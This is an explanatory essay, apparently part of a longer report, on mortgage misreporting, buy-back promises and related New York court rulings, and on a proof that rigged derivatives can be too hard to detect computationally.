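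In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked for evidence of what insiders believed by examining the home purchases and sales of mid-level managers who worked in securitization. People have good reason to be careful with their own money, whatever their employer rewards, so managers who saw a crash coming in 2004–2006 should have sold or at least avoided buying. According to the Tuck School of Business's *What the Bankers Knew*, the comparison groups were lawyers and Wall Street stock analysts, who had no special knowledge of mortgages.

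The securitization managers were more likely than either group to buy second homes or move into more expensive ones, and their overall gains and losses on housing were significantly worse. In *Knowledge vs. Incentives*, Kling quotes the finding that the difference was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York, and that better financing terms didn't explain it.

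People also buy houses to live in, so a house purchase is an imperfect measure of beliefs. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) calls the study's premise "somewhat flimsy" and points to the mansion of the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund known for betting against mortgage securities. A manager with a large bonus might buy a bigger house despite doubts about the market. Comparing the managers with stock analysts reduces this problem but may not remove it, since bonuses in the two jobs may not have grown equally.

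Cheng and colleagues also accept that securitization may have led to lax screening. They conclude only that the average manager did not expect it to cause trouble in the wider housing market. A manager could know that lenders were barely checking borrowers and still expect rising house prices to prevent large losses.

### How much weak screening can explain

Shared optimism best explains the mistakes that nearly everyone made. It explains why investors paid so much for mortgage securities, why lenders kept loans that later cost them heavily, and why write-offs rose sharply even at banks that sold few loans. All of this is hard to explain if insiders were knowingly selling bad loans to others.

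Optimism is less useful for explaining differences between lenders in the same market at the same time. Banks that sold more of their loans distinguished less among similar borrowers, and brokers' loans did worse than the records predicted while correspondents' loans did not. If everyone had been equally optimistic, we would not expect either difference. Weak incentives to screen explain both more naturally, although some lenders may also have been more optimistic than others.

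In Purnanandam's comparison, write-offs rose to five times their starting level at the banks that lent most for resale, and to two or three times at those that lent least. So roughly a quarter to a half of the increase at the first group would probably have happened anyway. The rest is an upper estimate of what lending for resale added there, because it includes the effects of buyers' choices and of the loans' ages. Similarly, for loans made in 2006, later house prices explained all but about six percentage points of the error in Rajan and colleagues' refitted model. Weak screening can account for only part of that remainder, which also includes the effects of false data and everything else the model left out.

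Neither calculation measures how much of the crisis weak screening caused, because the causes interact. While house prices are rising, a borrower who can't pay can usually sell the house and repay the loan, so poor screening costs the lender little. When prices fall, the same borrower defaults. A careful lender would have had fewer such borrowers and so lost less from the same fall in prices.

Easy lending may also have helped push up house prices in the first place. *Why Housing?* (2012), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, argues that the bubble grew out of the shift from government-backed to private securitization, which let intermediaries profit from what borrowers and investors couldn't see. If so, the lending chain caused some of the damage that these studies attribute to house prices. Foote and colleagues would reject that. Comparing banks can't settle the question,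 because they all lent during the same national boom.

The direct effect of weak screening was therefore probably to raise default rates by a few percentage points, mainly at particular lenders and for particular kinds of loan. The extra defaults were enough to do serious harm when house prices fell, but too few to explain the crisis without that fall.

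## What loan files and court cases show about false statements and buy-backs

Some of the information that did reach investors was false. A house might be worth less than the file stated, or the borrower might never have meant to live in it. Sellers had usually promised in writing that such information was true and that they would buy back any loan for which it was false. This section uses audits of loan records to show how common false statements were and court cases to show how well the promises protected investors.

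### Checking what investors were told

Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, looked for hidden second mortgages by comparing the data investors received with the same borrowers' files at a credit bureau. Suppose a buyer borrows $160,000 against a $200,000 house and takes a second mortgage for the other $40,000. The buyer has put in no money of their own, but if the seller of the first mortgage reports only that loan, investors will think the buyer has put in 20% of the price.

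More than 7% of the loans reported as having no second mortgage did have one, or 13.6% under a broader definition. Among loans for buying a house, the figure was over 14%. The files for loans with an unreported second mortgage understated the borrower's total debt by an average of about 20% of the house's value. These loans were about 10 percentage points more likely to default than similar loans without a second mortgage, an increase of about 70%.

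Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?*, looked for three kinds of false statement in 3.1 million loans made from 2002 to 2007 and found at least one in about 48% of them. Those loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent. Strauss (2016), in a digest of the paper, gives the breakdown below.

| What the file misstated | How the study detected it | Share of loans | Increase in likelihood of default |
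|---|---|---|---|
| Second mortgage | County records showed one made on the same day | 13.4% of loans reporting none | 97% |
| Who would live in the house | Tax bills went to a different, nonbusiness address | 7.7% of loans marked as owner-occupied | 8% |
| Value of the house | Appraisal was well above a computer model's estimate | 44.9% | 34% |

The total of 48% depends mostly on the appraisals, which are the weakest part of the evidence. Economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta criticized an early version of the study in the Atlanta Fed's *Misrepresentation, or a Failure in Due Diligence?* (2013). They argued that an appraiser and a computer will often disagree for the same reason two people guess different numbers of jelly beans in a jar.

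Honest appraisals should fall below the computer's estimate about as often as above it. Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, found that appraisals were higher 60% of the time and almost never below the agreed purchase price. So appraisers did lean upward, but many of the appraisals in the 44.9% were probably honest. The other two kinds of false statement are better established because the loan files conflict with public records.

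### Where the false statements entered

Piskorski and colleagues also obtained the internal database of a large subprime lender. In almost all cases where investors had not been told about a second mortgage, the lender knew about it, and it had usually made both loans itself. The information was therefore lost somewhere between the lender's records and the data given to investors. A second mortgage is hard information, so even facts that are easy to record on a form can get lost.

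Some second mortgages were probably missing from loan records because of bad record-keeping rather than deceit. Yavas and Zhu, in a draft of *Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, found that records omitted more than 40% of second mortgages, both on loans that lenders had sold and on loans they had kept, and a lender gains nothing by deceiving itself about its own loans. However, Griffin and Maturana found that the omissions cluster at credit scores that made loans easier to sell. They take this as a sign of intent, but lenders also changed their own procedures at such scores, as the dispute over 620 showed.

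False statements about who would live in the house probably began with the borrower. Lenders charged borrowers who falsely said they would live there less than they charged people who admitted to buying a second home, which suggests that the lenders believed them. A lender could have caught many of these borrowers by comparing addresses in public records, as Elul, Payne and Tilson (2019) did in *Owner-Occupancy Fraud and Mortgage Performance*. They estimate that such borrowers accounted for one-sixth of the loans in default by the end of 2008.

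Lenders charged slightly more for loans with inflated appraisals, so they probably doubted the valuations. Inflation was most common in refinancings. A refinancing has no sale price for the appraiser to aim for, so the lender may have told the appraiser what figure it needed.

Neither audit covers income. In *Ten Years of Evidence*, a review of research on fraud in the crisis, Griffin (2020) cites estimates that low-documentation borrowers at one bank overstated their incomes by 7–13%. Most of the exaggeration came from salaried employees, whose pay the lender could easily have checked.

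Securitizers could have caught all of this, because they paid outside firms to read loan files. According to Strauss, these firms typically read only 3–10% of a pool, and in one sample 28% of the loans failed to meet the guidelines. If a firm reads 50 loans from a pool of 1,000 and 14 fail, about 266 of the 950 unread loans would probably fail too, so a bank that removes only the 14 barely improves the pool.

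Many banks did not remove even those. In settlements with the US Department of Justice, 11 banks acknowledged practices such as putting loans into pools after reviewers had failed them, and not extending the results of small samples to the rest of the pool. Griffin concludes that the banks knowingly committed fraud. He has an interest in the question because he has consulted for the Justice Department and owns a company that is suing banks over mortgage securities, but the banks' acknowledgments do not depend on his judgment. Reviewers at these banks had identified bad loans, but the people who received the results had little reason to act on them.

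### Whether investors already expected false statements

Foote, Gerardi and Willen, who attribute the crisis mainly to shared optimism about house prices, doubt that the false statements mattered much. In the Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), they argue that investors expected some lying and allowed for it. Investors based their default forecasts on the records of earlier loans, some of which had also gone to borrowers who lied. As long as lying did not become more common, the forecasts would already include its effects.

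In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers predicted that subprime pools would lose about 17% if house prices fell 5% a year for three years. Prices fell twice as fast, and by 2013 the expected losses were about 23%. The analysts therefore understood the loans fairly well, but thought such a fall in prices was unlikely.

The same economists calculate how wrong an investor who believed every loan file could have been. They assume that 15% of loans contain a false statement and that those loans default 1.6 times as often as the rest. Actual defaults would then be 0.85 + (0.15 × 1.6) = 1.09 times the forecast. If the investor forecast a default rate of 8%, the actual rate would be 8.72%. But defaults on loans made in 2006 exceeded expectations by about 40 percentage points.

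This understates the effect because it applies the ratio to the low default rate investors had forecast. If 48% of loans actually defaulted, a ratio of 1.09 means the false statements hid about 4 points of risk, not 0.72. Griffin and Maturana's figures of 48% and 51% give a ratio of about 1.24 and a hidden risk of about 9 points. That is less than a quarter of the shortfall, even with the disputed appraisals included.

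Misstated occupancy also became only slightly more common, rising from about 11% of loans in 2002 to 13% in 2006 in the early version of Griffin and Maturana's data. So this kind of lying can't explain why the errors in Rajan and colleagues' default model grew so much over those years. Exaggerated incomes might explain part of the growth, but neither audit measured them.

But investors who expected an average amount of lying still could not tell which pools had the most. Piskorski and colleagues found that pools with hidden second mortgages did not sell at a discount. Kruger and Maturana found that borrowers with inflated appraisals paid higher interest rates, but the prices of the securities hardly reflected the inflated appraisals. A securitizer that rejected misdescribed loans therefore got no better price, so its written promises were its main reason to be honest.

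### How a buy-back promise works

Lawyers use "representations and warranties" for a seller's contractual statements about its loans, and "putback" for a demand that the seller buy back a loan because one of those statements was false. The New York Court of Appeals describes a typical arrangement in *ACE Securities Corp. v DB Structured Products, Inc.* (2015). In 2006 DB Structured Products, part of Deutsche Bank, bought 8,815 loans from at least three lenders. It sold them through an affiliate to a trust, which issued $500 million of securities.

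1. The seller made more than 50 statements about the loans, covering the facts as they stood on March 28, 2006, the day the deal closed.
2. Somebody had to discover that a statement was false. The trust could inspect the loan files, but it had no duty to.
3. The trustee, HSBC, had to notify the seller promptly and ask it to cure the defect within 60 days.
4. If the seller did not, it had to buy the loan back within 90 days of the notice.
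5. If the seller refused, the trustee could sue. If the trustee failed to act within 15 days of a written request, investors with at least 25% of the votes could enforce some of its rights themselves.

The seller promised only that the facts in the loan file were true. If the file was accurate and the borrower defaulted after losing a job, the trust bore the loss. Under risk retention, by contrast, the seller shares losses whatever their cause.

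Each buyer in the chain normally has a claim like this against the party that sold it the loan. The trust can return a loan to the securitizer, which can return it to the lender. The lender may have a claim against the broker. In principle, the loss moves back until it reaches whoever introduced the false statement.

### One bad loan on its way back

The loans in the ACE pool averaged about $57,000. In a hypothetical case, one of the borrowers says he will live in the house but rents it out, then stops paying in 2009, and the trust recovers nothing.

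Investors learn from a monthly report that payments have stopped, but not that the borrower never moved in. To find that out, they would have to compare the loan file with outside records, and the trustee's agents hold the file. An investor who hired someone to check a single loan would pay for the work but share the benefit with everyone who has a claim on the pool. In the ACE case, investors lost almost $330 million before two funds with exactly the required 25% of votes between them paid for a review of some of the loans. According to the reviewers, 99% of those loans failed to meet at least one promise made about them.

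The funds then needed the trustee, HSBC, to act. They wrote to it on January 12, 2012, warning that time was running out, but HSBC neither sued nor got the seller to agree to extend the deadline. With none of its own money at stake, a trustee had little reason to start an expensive lawsuit. Some investors later sued trustees for inaction. *NCUA v. U.S. Bank* (2023), a suit on behalf of three failed credit unions, shows one obstacle to such suits. A trustee's duties normally increase after an "event of default". In these contracts, that event occurred only if the company supervising the loans broke its duties, the trustee sent it a written notice, and the company then failed to fix the problem. A trustee could therefore avoid the additional duties by never sending the notice.

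If the trustee does act and the securitizer pays, the securitizer can seek repayment from the lender. By 2009, many subprime lenders no longer existed. In the New Century deal, for example, the 26 statements in the prospectus came from the lender, which filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. A claim based on those statements could recover only the share that the company's creditors eventually received. A broker that had worked on commission would probably have little to pay with either, and the borrower had already defaulted. The loss therefore falls on the last party in the chain that can pay and that somebody brought a valid claim against in time. If there is no such party, the investors bear the loss.

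The risk of insolvency also weakens the buy-back promise before any loan goes bad. Suppose a lender with $20 million of its own money has sold 5,000 mortgages like the ones in the earlier examples. Screening costs $400 a loan, and each buy-back costs the lender $80,000 after it sells the house. Assume that half of all defaulting loans contain a false statement and that buyers return all of these.

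| | Cost of buy-backs with screening | Cost of buy-backs without screening | What screening saves the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times (6% or 10% default) | $12 million | $20 million | $8 million |
| Slump (16% or 20% default) | $32 million | $40 million | $0 |

In normal times, spending $2 million on screening saves the lender $8 million. In a slump, it loses its $20 million and closes whether or not it screened. This is the "fair weather" problem of a thin first-loss piece. The lender may fail even earlier for lack of cash, because it has to buy back each loan at full price before it can sell the house. Buying back 150 loans of $200,000 each takes $30 million, which this lender would have to borrow.

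### What New York's courts required

Three rulings by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, determined how much many investors could recover. New York allows six years to sue for breach of contract, and the two funds in the ACE case sued on March 28, 2012, six years to the day after the deal closed. The trust argued that the six years began when the seller refused to buy back the loans, and the trial judge agreed. The Court of Appeals disagreed, ruling that the period began when the seller made the statements, even though nobody knew about the breach, because the statements were already true or false that day.

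The court compared the case with an earlier one about a roof, in which the seller had promised to make any repairs needed over 20 years. Each failure to repair was therefore a new breach of contract. DB Structured Products, however, had made no promise about how the loans would perform in future, and buying back a loan was only the remedy for a false statement.

The suit also came too early, because the seller had not yet had its 60 days to cure and 90 days to buy back. To allow that time and still sue before the deadline, the trustee would have had to send notice by December 29, 2011, two weeks before the funds wrote to it. Sellers and investors cannot avoid this problem by agreeing to start the limitation period later. The same court refused to enforce such a clause in *Deutsche Bank National Trust Co. v. Flagstar Capital Markets* (2018), according to Justia's summary.

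The second ruling concerned Ambac, an insurer that had guaranteed payments on 17 of the lender Countrywide's securitizations. According to Orrick's *New York Court of Appeals Requires Ambac to Follow Repurchase Protocol*, the deals contained $25 billion of mortgages. Ambac alleged fraud and breach of contract, and wanted $2.2 billion for the claims it had paid. According to Justia's summary of *Ambac Assurance Corp. v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* (2018), the court decided that to prove fraud, Ambac had to show that it had reasonably relied on Countrywide's statements and had lost money because they were false. Ambac could recover losses only from loans that broke Countrywide's promises, not from sound loans that failed in the housing crash. For breach of contract, its sole remedy was to have bad loans cured or bought back.

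With that as the sole remedy, lying can be profitable even for a seller that expects to pay every valid claim. Suppose a loan with a 20% chance of default is worth $200,000, and one with a 40% chance is worth $180,000. By hiding a second mortgage, a seller can get $200,000 for the riskier loan, a gain of $20,000. If the loan defaults and the buyer proves the breach, taking it back costs the seller $80,000. When d is the chance that a buyer catches the breach after a default, the expected cost is

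40% × d × $80,000 = $32,000 × d.

Lying therefore pays unless buyers catch at least 62.5% of such breaches, and the threshold is higher still if the bill arrives years later.

The third ruling made it harder to pursue many breaches at once. Starting in 2011, the trustee, U.S. Bank, flagged about 1,204 loans to DLJ Mortgage Capital. Orrick's *New York Court of Appeals narrows trust's RMBS repurchase action* (2022) reports that the alleged breaches included misstated incomes and occupancy. The trustee's expert later reviewed 1,059 loans and judged that 783 did not meet the promises made about them, but the letters sent before the suit had named only 303 of these, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2022). The court held that the contract required notice for each loan, so the trustee could not rely on its letters for the other 480.

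Those 303 loans are 39% of the ones the expert rejected, well below the 62.5% in the example. DLJ's motion before the New York Court of Appeals challenged only claims based on the trustee's notice, so after the ruling a seller could still be liable for bad loans it had discovered itself. The trustee would have to prove what the seller knew.

Later rulings reduced the legal risk to some sellers of not reporting bad loans. In a separate suit against DLJ, a trial judge dismissed claims because the trustee gave notice too late, according to Eilender, Kissane and colleagues' *RMBS Trustee's Failure to Provide Timely Notice of Breach of Representations* (2024). The trustee then tried to add a claim that DLJ should have reported the bad loans it found. The judge refused, holding that the contract did not require DLJ to do so, as Eilender and colleagues report in *Leave to Amend to Add Failure-to-Notify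 Claim Denied* (2024). In 2025 an appeals court ruled in *U.S. Bank v. EquiFirst* that where a seller must buy back bad loans, a trustee cannot bring a separate claim over the seller's failure to report them. This account comes from Casemine's *Clarification of Pre-Suit Notice as Condition Precedent in RMBS Repurchase Obligations*, which discusses a later decision about notices from 2019.

### Whether liability came in time

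Griffin counts at least $137 billion in public settlements over the making and packaging of fraudulent mortgage securities, about 5% of the $2.7 trillion private market at its peak. In two of the largest, Bank of America settled with the Justice Department and other authorities for $16.65 billion in 2014, and JPMorgan Chase did so for $13 billion in 2013. Among the rating agencies, Standard & Poor's settled for $1.375 billion and Moody's for $864 million. Most of this money came from government cases, which did not have to follow the buy-back procedure.

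These payments came after the loans were made, so they could have changed lending in 2006 only if lenders had expected them. The managers who approved the loans also had little to fear personally. Griffin notes that over 1,700 bankers went to prison after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, whereas only one person was convicted of defrauding a bank after 2008. He and his coauthors found no systematic evidence that employers punished even those who had signed fraudulent loan documents, or that signing them hurt their job prospects.

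One form of liability did take effect quickly. Lenders had to buy back loans that defaulted almost immediately, whether or not anyone had lied. In early 2006 these buy-backs cost so little that lenders could treat them as an ordinary expense. The lenders that misreported most grew fastest until 2006, when early defaults began to put them out of business. Because the penalty was tiny during the boom and then large enough to ruin them, lenders had little warning that might have led them to screen more carefully.

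After the crisis, the Mortgage Bankers Association argued in the ACE case that liability without a time limit would burden the housing market. Others argued that investors would suffer if the promises lapsed after six years. Federal Home Loan Banks, which had bought mortgage securities, told the court they had expected protection for the life of the investment.

The lenders' argument has some merit, because even a careful lender makes mistakes in its files. Suppose a buyer can find some technical breach in 20% of defaulted loans, and each buy-back costs the lender $80,000. A borrower with a 3% chance of default then adds $480 to the lender's expected costs, and one with a 10% chance adds $1,600. A lender with New Century's profit of about $1,800 a loan might turn away the riskier borrower, even if it had checked the application thoroughly and would have made the loan at its own risk for a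 slightly higher rate.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac responded by limiting their own putbacks. For loans they bought from January 2013, they gave up many of their rights to demand a buy-back once the borrower had made 36 monthly payments on time, but kept those rights for serious problems such as fraud. If a loan defaults after three years of on-time payments, a mistake in the application is less likely to be the cause, so the limit removes many weak claims. It also lets some false statements go unpunished if house prices rise during those three years.

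Laufer and Paciorek found that lenders raised their minimum credit scores after the crash, which is consistent with the argument that liability reduced lending. But lenders had just suffered heavy losses on risky borrowers, and those losses would have made them more cautious even without the threat of putbacks. The briefs in the ACE case assert that liability would harm lending, or that its absence would harm investors, but the court ruled on the wording of the contract and measured neither effect.

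## A proof that rigged derivatives can be too hard to detect

A seller can mislead investors without making a false statement about any loan. Suppose it is selling many pools and knows that some of its loans are worse than they look. If it puts far more of the bad loans into a few pools than chance would, those pools are worth much less than buyers think. Promises about the facts in each loan file would not cover this, because the seller deceives buyers through how it groups the loans.

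Buyers who can see what is in every pool could look for a suspicious pattern. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) prove in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that, under a certain assumption, no practical amount of computing would reveal it. Their proof is about derivatives, which are contracts, such as CDOs, whose payoff depends on other assets.

### How a few bad loans can sink a pool

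Suppose a seller has 100,000 loans in 1,000 groups of 100. The loans in a group look alike, for example because they went to borrowers in the same state with similar credit scores. The seller creates 1,000 derivatives, each based on a pool of 100 loans, one from each of 100 groups. A loan pays either $100,000 or nothing, and a good loan has a 50% chance of paying. That chance is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple, and Arora and colleagues also use it. Each derivative pays $3.5 million if no more than 65 of its loans default, and nothing otherwise. The seller keeps whatever else the loans pay.

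If every loan is good, about 50 in each pool default, and fewer than one derivative in 1,000 fails. Now suppose that 60 of the groups are bad, that all 6,000 loans in them will default, and that only the seller knows this.

| | Bad loans spread evenly | Bad loans concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans per pool | 6 in every pool | 33 in 100 pools, 3 in the other 900 |
| Chance that a derivative pays nothing | 0.5% | 60% in the 100 pools, 0.2% in the others |
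| Expected number that pay nothing | 5 | 62 |
| Expected value of all 1,000 derivatives | $3,483 million | $3,285 million |

Assigning the loans at random would lead to about six failures, which is almost as good for buyers as spreading the loans evenly. Concentrating the loans costs buyers nearly $200 million. The seller gains the same amount, because the loans pay the same total either way.

In larger pools, the seller needs a smaller percentage of bad loans to rig the derivative. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011), in a shorter version of the paper, compare this to an election in which everyone outside one bloc votes at random. The bloc has a good chance of deciding the result if it is about as large as the square root of the electorate. In a pool of 10,000 loans with a limit of 5,150 defaults, about 300 bad loans (3% of the pool) would make the derivative as likely to fail as to pay.

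### The planted dense subgraph problem

The buyer's task can be pictured as a graph with a dot for each group of loans and a dot for each derivative, where a line joins two dots if the derivative contains a loan from that group. The lines are random if the seller assigned the loans at random. If the seller rigged the derivatives, the graph contains a dense subgraph, which is a set of derivatives and a set of groups with more lines between them than chance would produce. The buyer doesn't know which groups are bad. Counting the lines at each dot doesn't help, because the seller can make those counts look normal.

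In the example above, a buyer could still find the rigged pools by comparing pools in pairs, because two rigged pools share about 23 groups and two ordinary ones share about 10. But suppose there are 100,000 groups, 6,000 of them bad, and 10,000 derivatives, of which the seller has rigged 200. Two ordinary pools then share a group about 10% of the time, and two rigged ones about 20% of the time. A shared group is therefore only weak evidence of rigging, yet the rigging still roughly triples the expected number of failures.

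To define the problem exactly, let N be the number of groups, M the number of derivatives and D the number of loans in each. Someone draws the graph in one of two ways:

1. Random: each derivative takes its loans from D groups chosen at random.
2. Planted: a random set of m derivatives and a random set of 2n groups are special. Each special derivative takes d of its loans from the special groups and the other D − d from groups chosen at random. The remaining derivatives choose at random as before, with a small adjustment that keeps the line counts similar.

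The problem is to look at the finished graph and tell, more reliably than by guessing, which method produced it. Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this, meaning none whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. The assumption covers large markets in which d is roughly √D, n and m grow somewhat faster than √N and √M, M × D is much larger than N, and

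(m × d² ÷ n)² is much smaller than M × D² ÷ N.

The last condition limits how many derivatives the seller can rig before known methods, such as counting small loops in the graph, would detect the rigging.

According to the theorem, if this assumption holds, a seller can build derivatives worth substantially less than randomly assembled ones, and no buyer limited to polynomial time can tell the difference. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of bad groups, but even in the small example there are about 10⁹⁷ ways to choose 60 groups out of 1,000.

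The ordinary densest subgraph problem sounds similar but is much easier, because it puts no limit on the subgraph's size. *A Linear-Time Approximation Scheme for the Densest Subgraph Problem* (2026) is one of many papers with fast methods for it.

### What the hidden information costs

Arora and colleagues measure the damage using the "lemon cost", a term based on George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000, but one car in five is a worthless lemon. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. The owner of a working car will sell only if getting cash is worth an extra $200 to them, and that $200 is the lemon cost.

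For derivatives, the lemon cost is the drop in expected payoff from having no bad groups to having 2n bad groups that the seller has placed where they hurt buyers most. In the small example, 6,000 bad loans would cost buyers $300 million if the seller sold all the loans directly. With derivatives, the same bad loans would cost buyers about $14 million if spread evenly and $212 million if concentrated.

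The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that derivatives can almost eliminate this cost. In his model, the seller puts everything into one pool, sells the safer tranche and keeps the riskier one. Buyers can tell how good the loans are from how much the seller chooses to keep. With many pools, buyers also have to judge how the seller divided the loans. The table shows approximate lemon costs in large markets, taking the expected payoff of a good group as roughly 1.

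| What the seller offers | Buyer with unlimited computing | Buyer limited to polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | n | n |
| All-or-nothing derivatives | n × N ÷ (M√D) | n × √(N ÷ M) |
| Ordinary tranches | n × N ÷ (MD) | n × √(N ÷ (MD)) |
| A CDO built from all-or-nothing derivatives | almost 0 | N ÷ 4 |
| A CDO built from ordinary tranches | almost 0 | n × √(N ÷ (MD)) |

Only the first buyer can identify and refuse rigged derivatives. For all-or-nothing derivatives, Arora and colleagues assume more groups than derivatives, which makes the second buyer's cost greater than n, so that buyer would do better to buy the loans directly. The cost can exceed n because a single default above the limit cancels a derivative's whole payment, and the seller keeps what the other loans pay.

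The result for ordinary tranches is much milder. If each group supplies 100 loans, the lemon cost is about 1% of n for the first buyer and 10% of n for the second. Rigging makes these derivatives worse, but they still protect buyers better than buying the loans directly would. The paper's claim that derivatives can amplify the cost of hidden information therefore depends on all-or-nothing derivatives. Arora and colleagues argue that real contracts can behave like all-or-nothing ones, because even a small loss on a supposedly safe tranche can lead to a downgrade, a lawsuit or a sharp fall in price.

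Honest sellers lose too, because buyers who can't rule out rigging pay less. In one of the paper's examples, 10% of the groups are bad, and the seller values a dollar of assets at only 90 cents because it needs cash. Compared with a world without hidden information, selling the loans directly costs this seller 6.2% of what the portfolio would be worth with no bad groups. Selling one large CDO costs it 1%. Selling many derivatives costs it about 2.3% if buyers can check for rigging and 8.5% if they can't. Not selling at all would cost it 9%.

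### Why buyers may be unable to prove it afterwards

In the simple model, buyers can identify the bad groups once the loans have paid or defaulted. All 100 loans in each bad group default, which would almost never happen in a good group. Buyers can then see that the seller concentrated the bad groups in certain pools. The failed derivatives would also be evidence of rigging, because about 60 of the 62 expected to fail are rigged.

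A seller is more likely to escape blame if bad groups are harder to tell from good ones. Arora and colleagues consider good groups with default rates from 20% to 80% and bad groups with rates from 50% to 80%. The bad groups have a higher average rate, 65% compared with 50%, but half of the good groups have rates in the same range as the bad ones. If many honest derivatives also fail, neither the failed loans nor the failed derivatives reveal which pools were rigged.

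This part of the argument also assumes that finding the planted subgraph is hard even if the buyer can tell that there is one. This second assumption does not follow from the first. If it holds, buyers might know that something was wrong with the portfolio but be unable to show a court which pools the seller had rigged.

A contract could instead fine the seller if anyone ever finds a dense subgraph. Arora and colleagues point out that an honest seller working under many constraints might create one by accident. A buyer who found it, by luck or by heavy computing, could collect the fine.

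### Whether the assumption still holds

Nobody has proved the assumption, which is stronger than the well-known conjecture that P does not equal NP. Under that conjecture, some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The assumption can hold only if the conjecture is true, because a computer can quickly check a suspected trap by counting lines, but the planted problem could be easy even then. P versus NP remained publicly unresolved in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported speculation about unpublished results.

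Some of the support for the assumption comes from a related problem called planted clique, in which the hidden part of the graph is a set of dots that are all joined to one another. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) gives better methods for cliques about as large as the square root of the number of dots, but still treats detecting much smaller ones as conjecturally hard. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) cites a series of proofs that, for some sizes, finding a planted dense subgraph is at least as hard as finding a planted clique. Those sizes may not include the ones Arora and colleagues use.

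Other support comes from "low-degree" tests, which look for hidden structure with fairly simple calculations, such as counting triangles. *Spectral recovery of a planted triangle-dense subgraph* (2026) shows that these tests fail on a related problem when the hidden part is smaller than the same square-root limit. Researchers often take such a failure as a sign that every fast algorithm will fail, but this inference is now less secure. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a 2026 paper titled "The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false".

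In October 2026, OpenAI's models also disproved a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a certain logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. OpenAI checked the proof with the program Lean, according to 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*.

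The proof does not refute the assumption about planted subgraphs, because it concerns the hardest cases of a puzzle rather than random graphs, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but still slower than polynomial. However, some earlier evidence that dense subgraphs are hard to find no longer counts, because it relied on the hypothesis. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, and none of their titles mentions planted cliques or planted dense subgraphs.

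The assumption therefore appears to stand, though with less support than it had in 2012. Much of the evidence for it was that experts had looked for a fast algorithm and failed, which is weaker evidence now that AI has found an algorithm many experts thought impossible. A better algorithm would not necessarily invalidate the result, since it might only reduce the number of derivatives a seller could safely rig.

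### Taking the choice away from the seller

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) proposes that sellers use a fixed, published graph that shows which numbered assets go into which derivative. A regulator could require this, or a seller could adopt it to attract buyers. The seller would still decide which asset gets which number. It's hard to check whether an arbitrary graph hides a dense subgraph, but mathematicians can construct some graphs that provably contain none. Buyers then only need to check that the seller used the published graph.

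Zuckerman uses expander graphs, which connect any small set of assets to almost as many different derivatives as possible. Most of the derivatives that contain a bad asset then contain only one, wherever the seller puts the bad assets. Suppose each asset goes into 100 derivatives and, on average, at least 95 of the derivatives containing a given bad asset contain no other bad asset. Moving the bad assets around can then change the total value of any tranche by at most 5% of the largest loss they could cause. Unlike the simple model above, Zuckerman's model allows loans to default together when house prices fall.

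Buyers still lose money on the bad assets, because the graph only prevents the seller from increasing the loss by placing those assets strategically. The proof also requires fewer than one bad asset per derivative on average, so it would not cover the example with six. The guarantee is weaker still for graphs that mathematicians can construct. Even with a billion assets and a billion derivatives, Zuckerman's formula gives a useful guarantee only if there are fewer than ten bad assets. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the graphs might do much better in practice.

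A public lottery would be simpler. Arora and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could supply the random numbers for assigning loans. Zuckerman warns against letting the seller generate them, for example from the current time, because the seller could try different times or rename the loans until it liked the result. Requiring the seller to publish a numbered list of its loans before the draw would prevent this. A random assignment could still produce a harmful pattern by chance, but in a large market that is extremely unlikely.

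Two other remedies would do less. Banning CDOs built from other derivatives would remove the worst case in the table, where the buyer's loss reaches N ÷ 4. For ordinary tranches, a ban would not reduce the limited buyer's estimated loss, which is the same with or without the second layer. The ban would still avoid a case that Zuckerman's proof leaves open.

The other remedy is to make the seller keep the first-loss piece. In Arora and colleagues' model of ordinary tranches, the seller already keeps it, and rigging is still profitable. The first-loss piece in any one pool can lose no more than its full value, so the seller gains by concentrating losses in a few pools and protecting the rest. In the earlier example, making the seller keep 5% of every derivative would reduce its gain from rigging by only 5%, to about $189 million.

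### Whether sellers did this before 2008

The theorem shows that sellers could hide such a pattern, not that any did. It assumes that every buyer can see every pool, but much of the market before 2008 was private. A seller had little need for an undetectable pattern when nobody could see all of its derivatives. Cruder methods would probably have worked, because so few loan files were checked and rating agencies relied on simple simulations.

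The best-known accusation of rigging involved a cruder method. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with Paulson, an investor betting against mortgages, to choose especially bad ones for a derivative called Abacus. According to the 2011 version of Arora and colleagues' paper, two banks that did not know how Goldman had chosen the mortgages lost almost $1 billion. If the allegation is true, Goldman misled the banks about who had picked the mortgages for one deal, which doesn't require hiding a pattern across thousands of deals.

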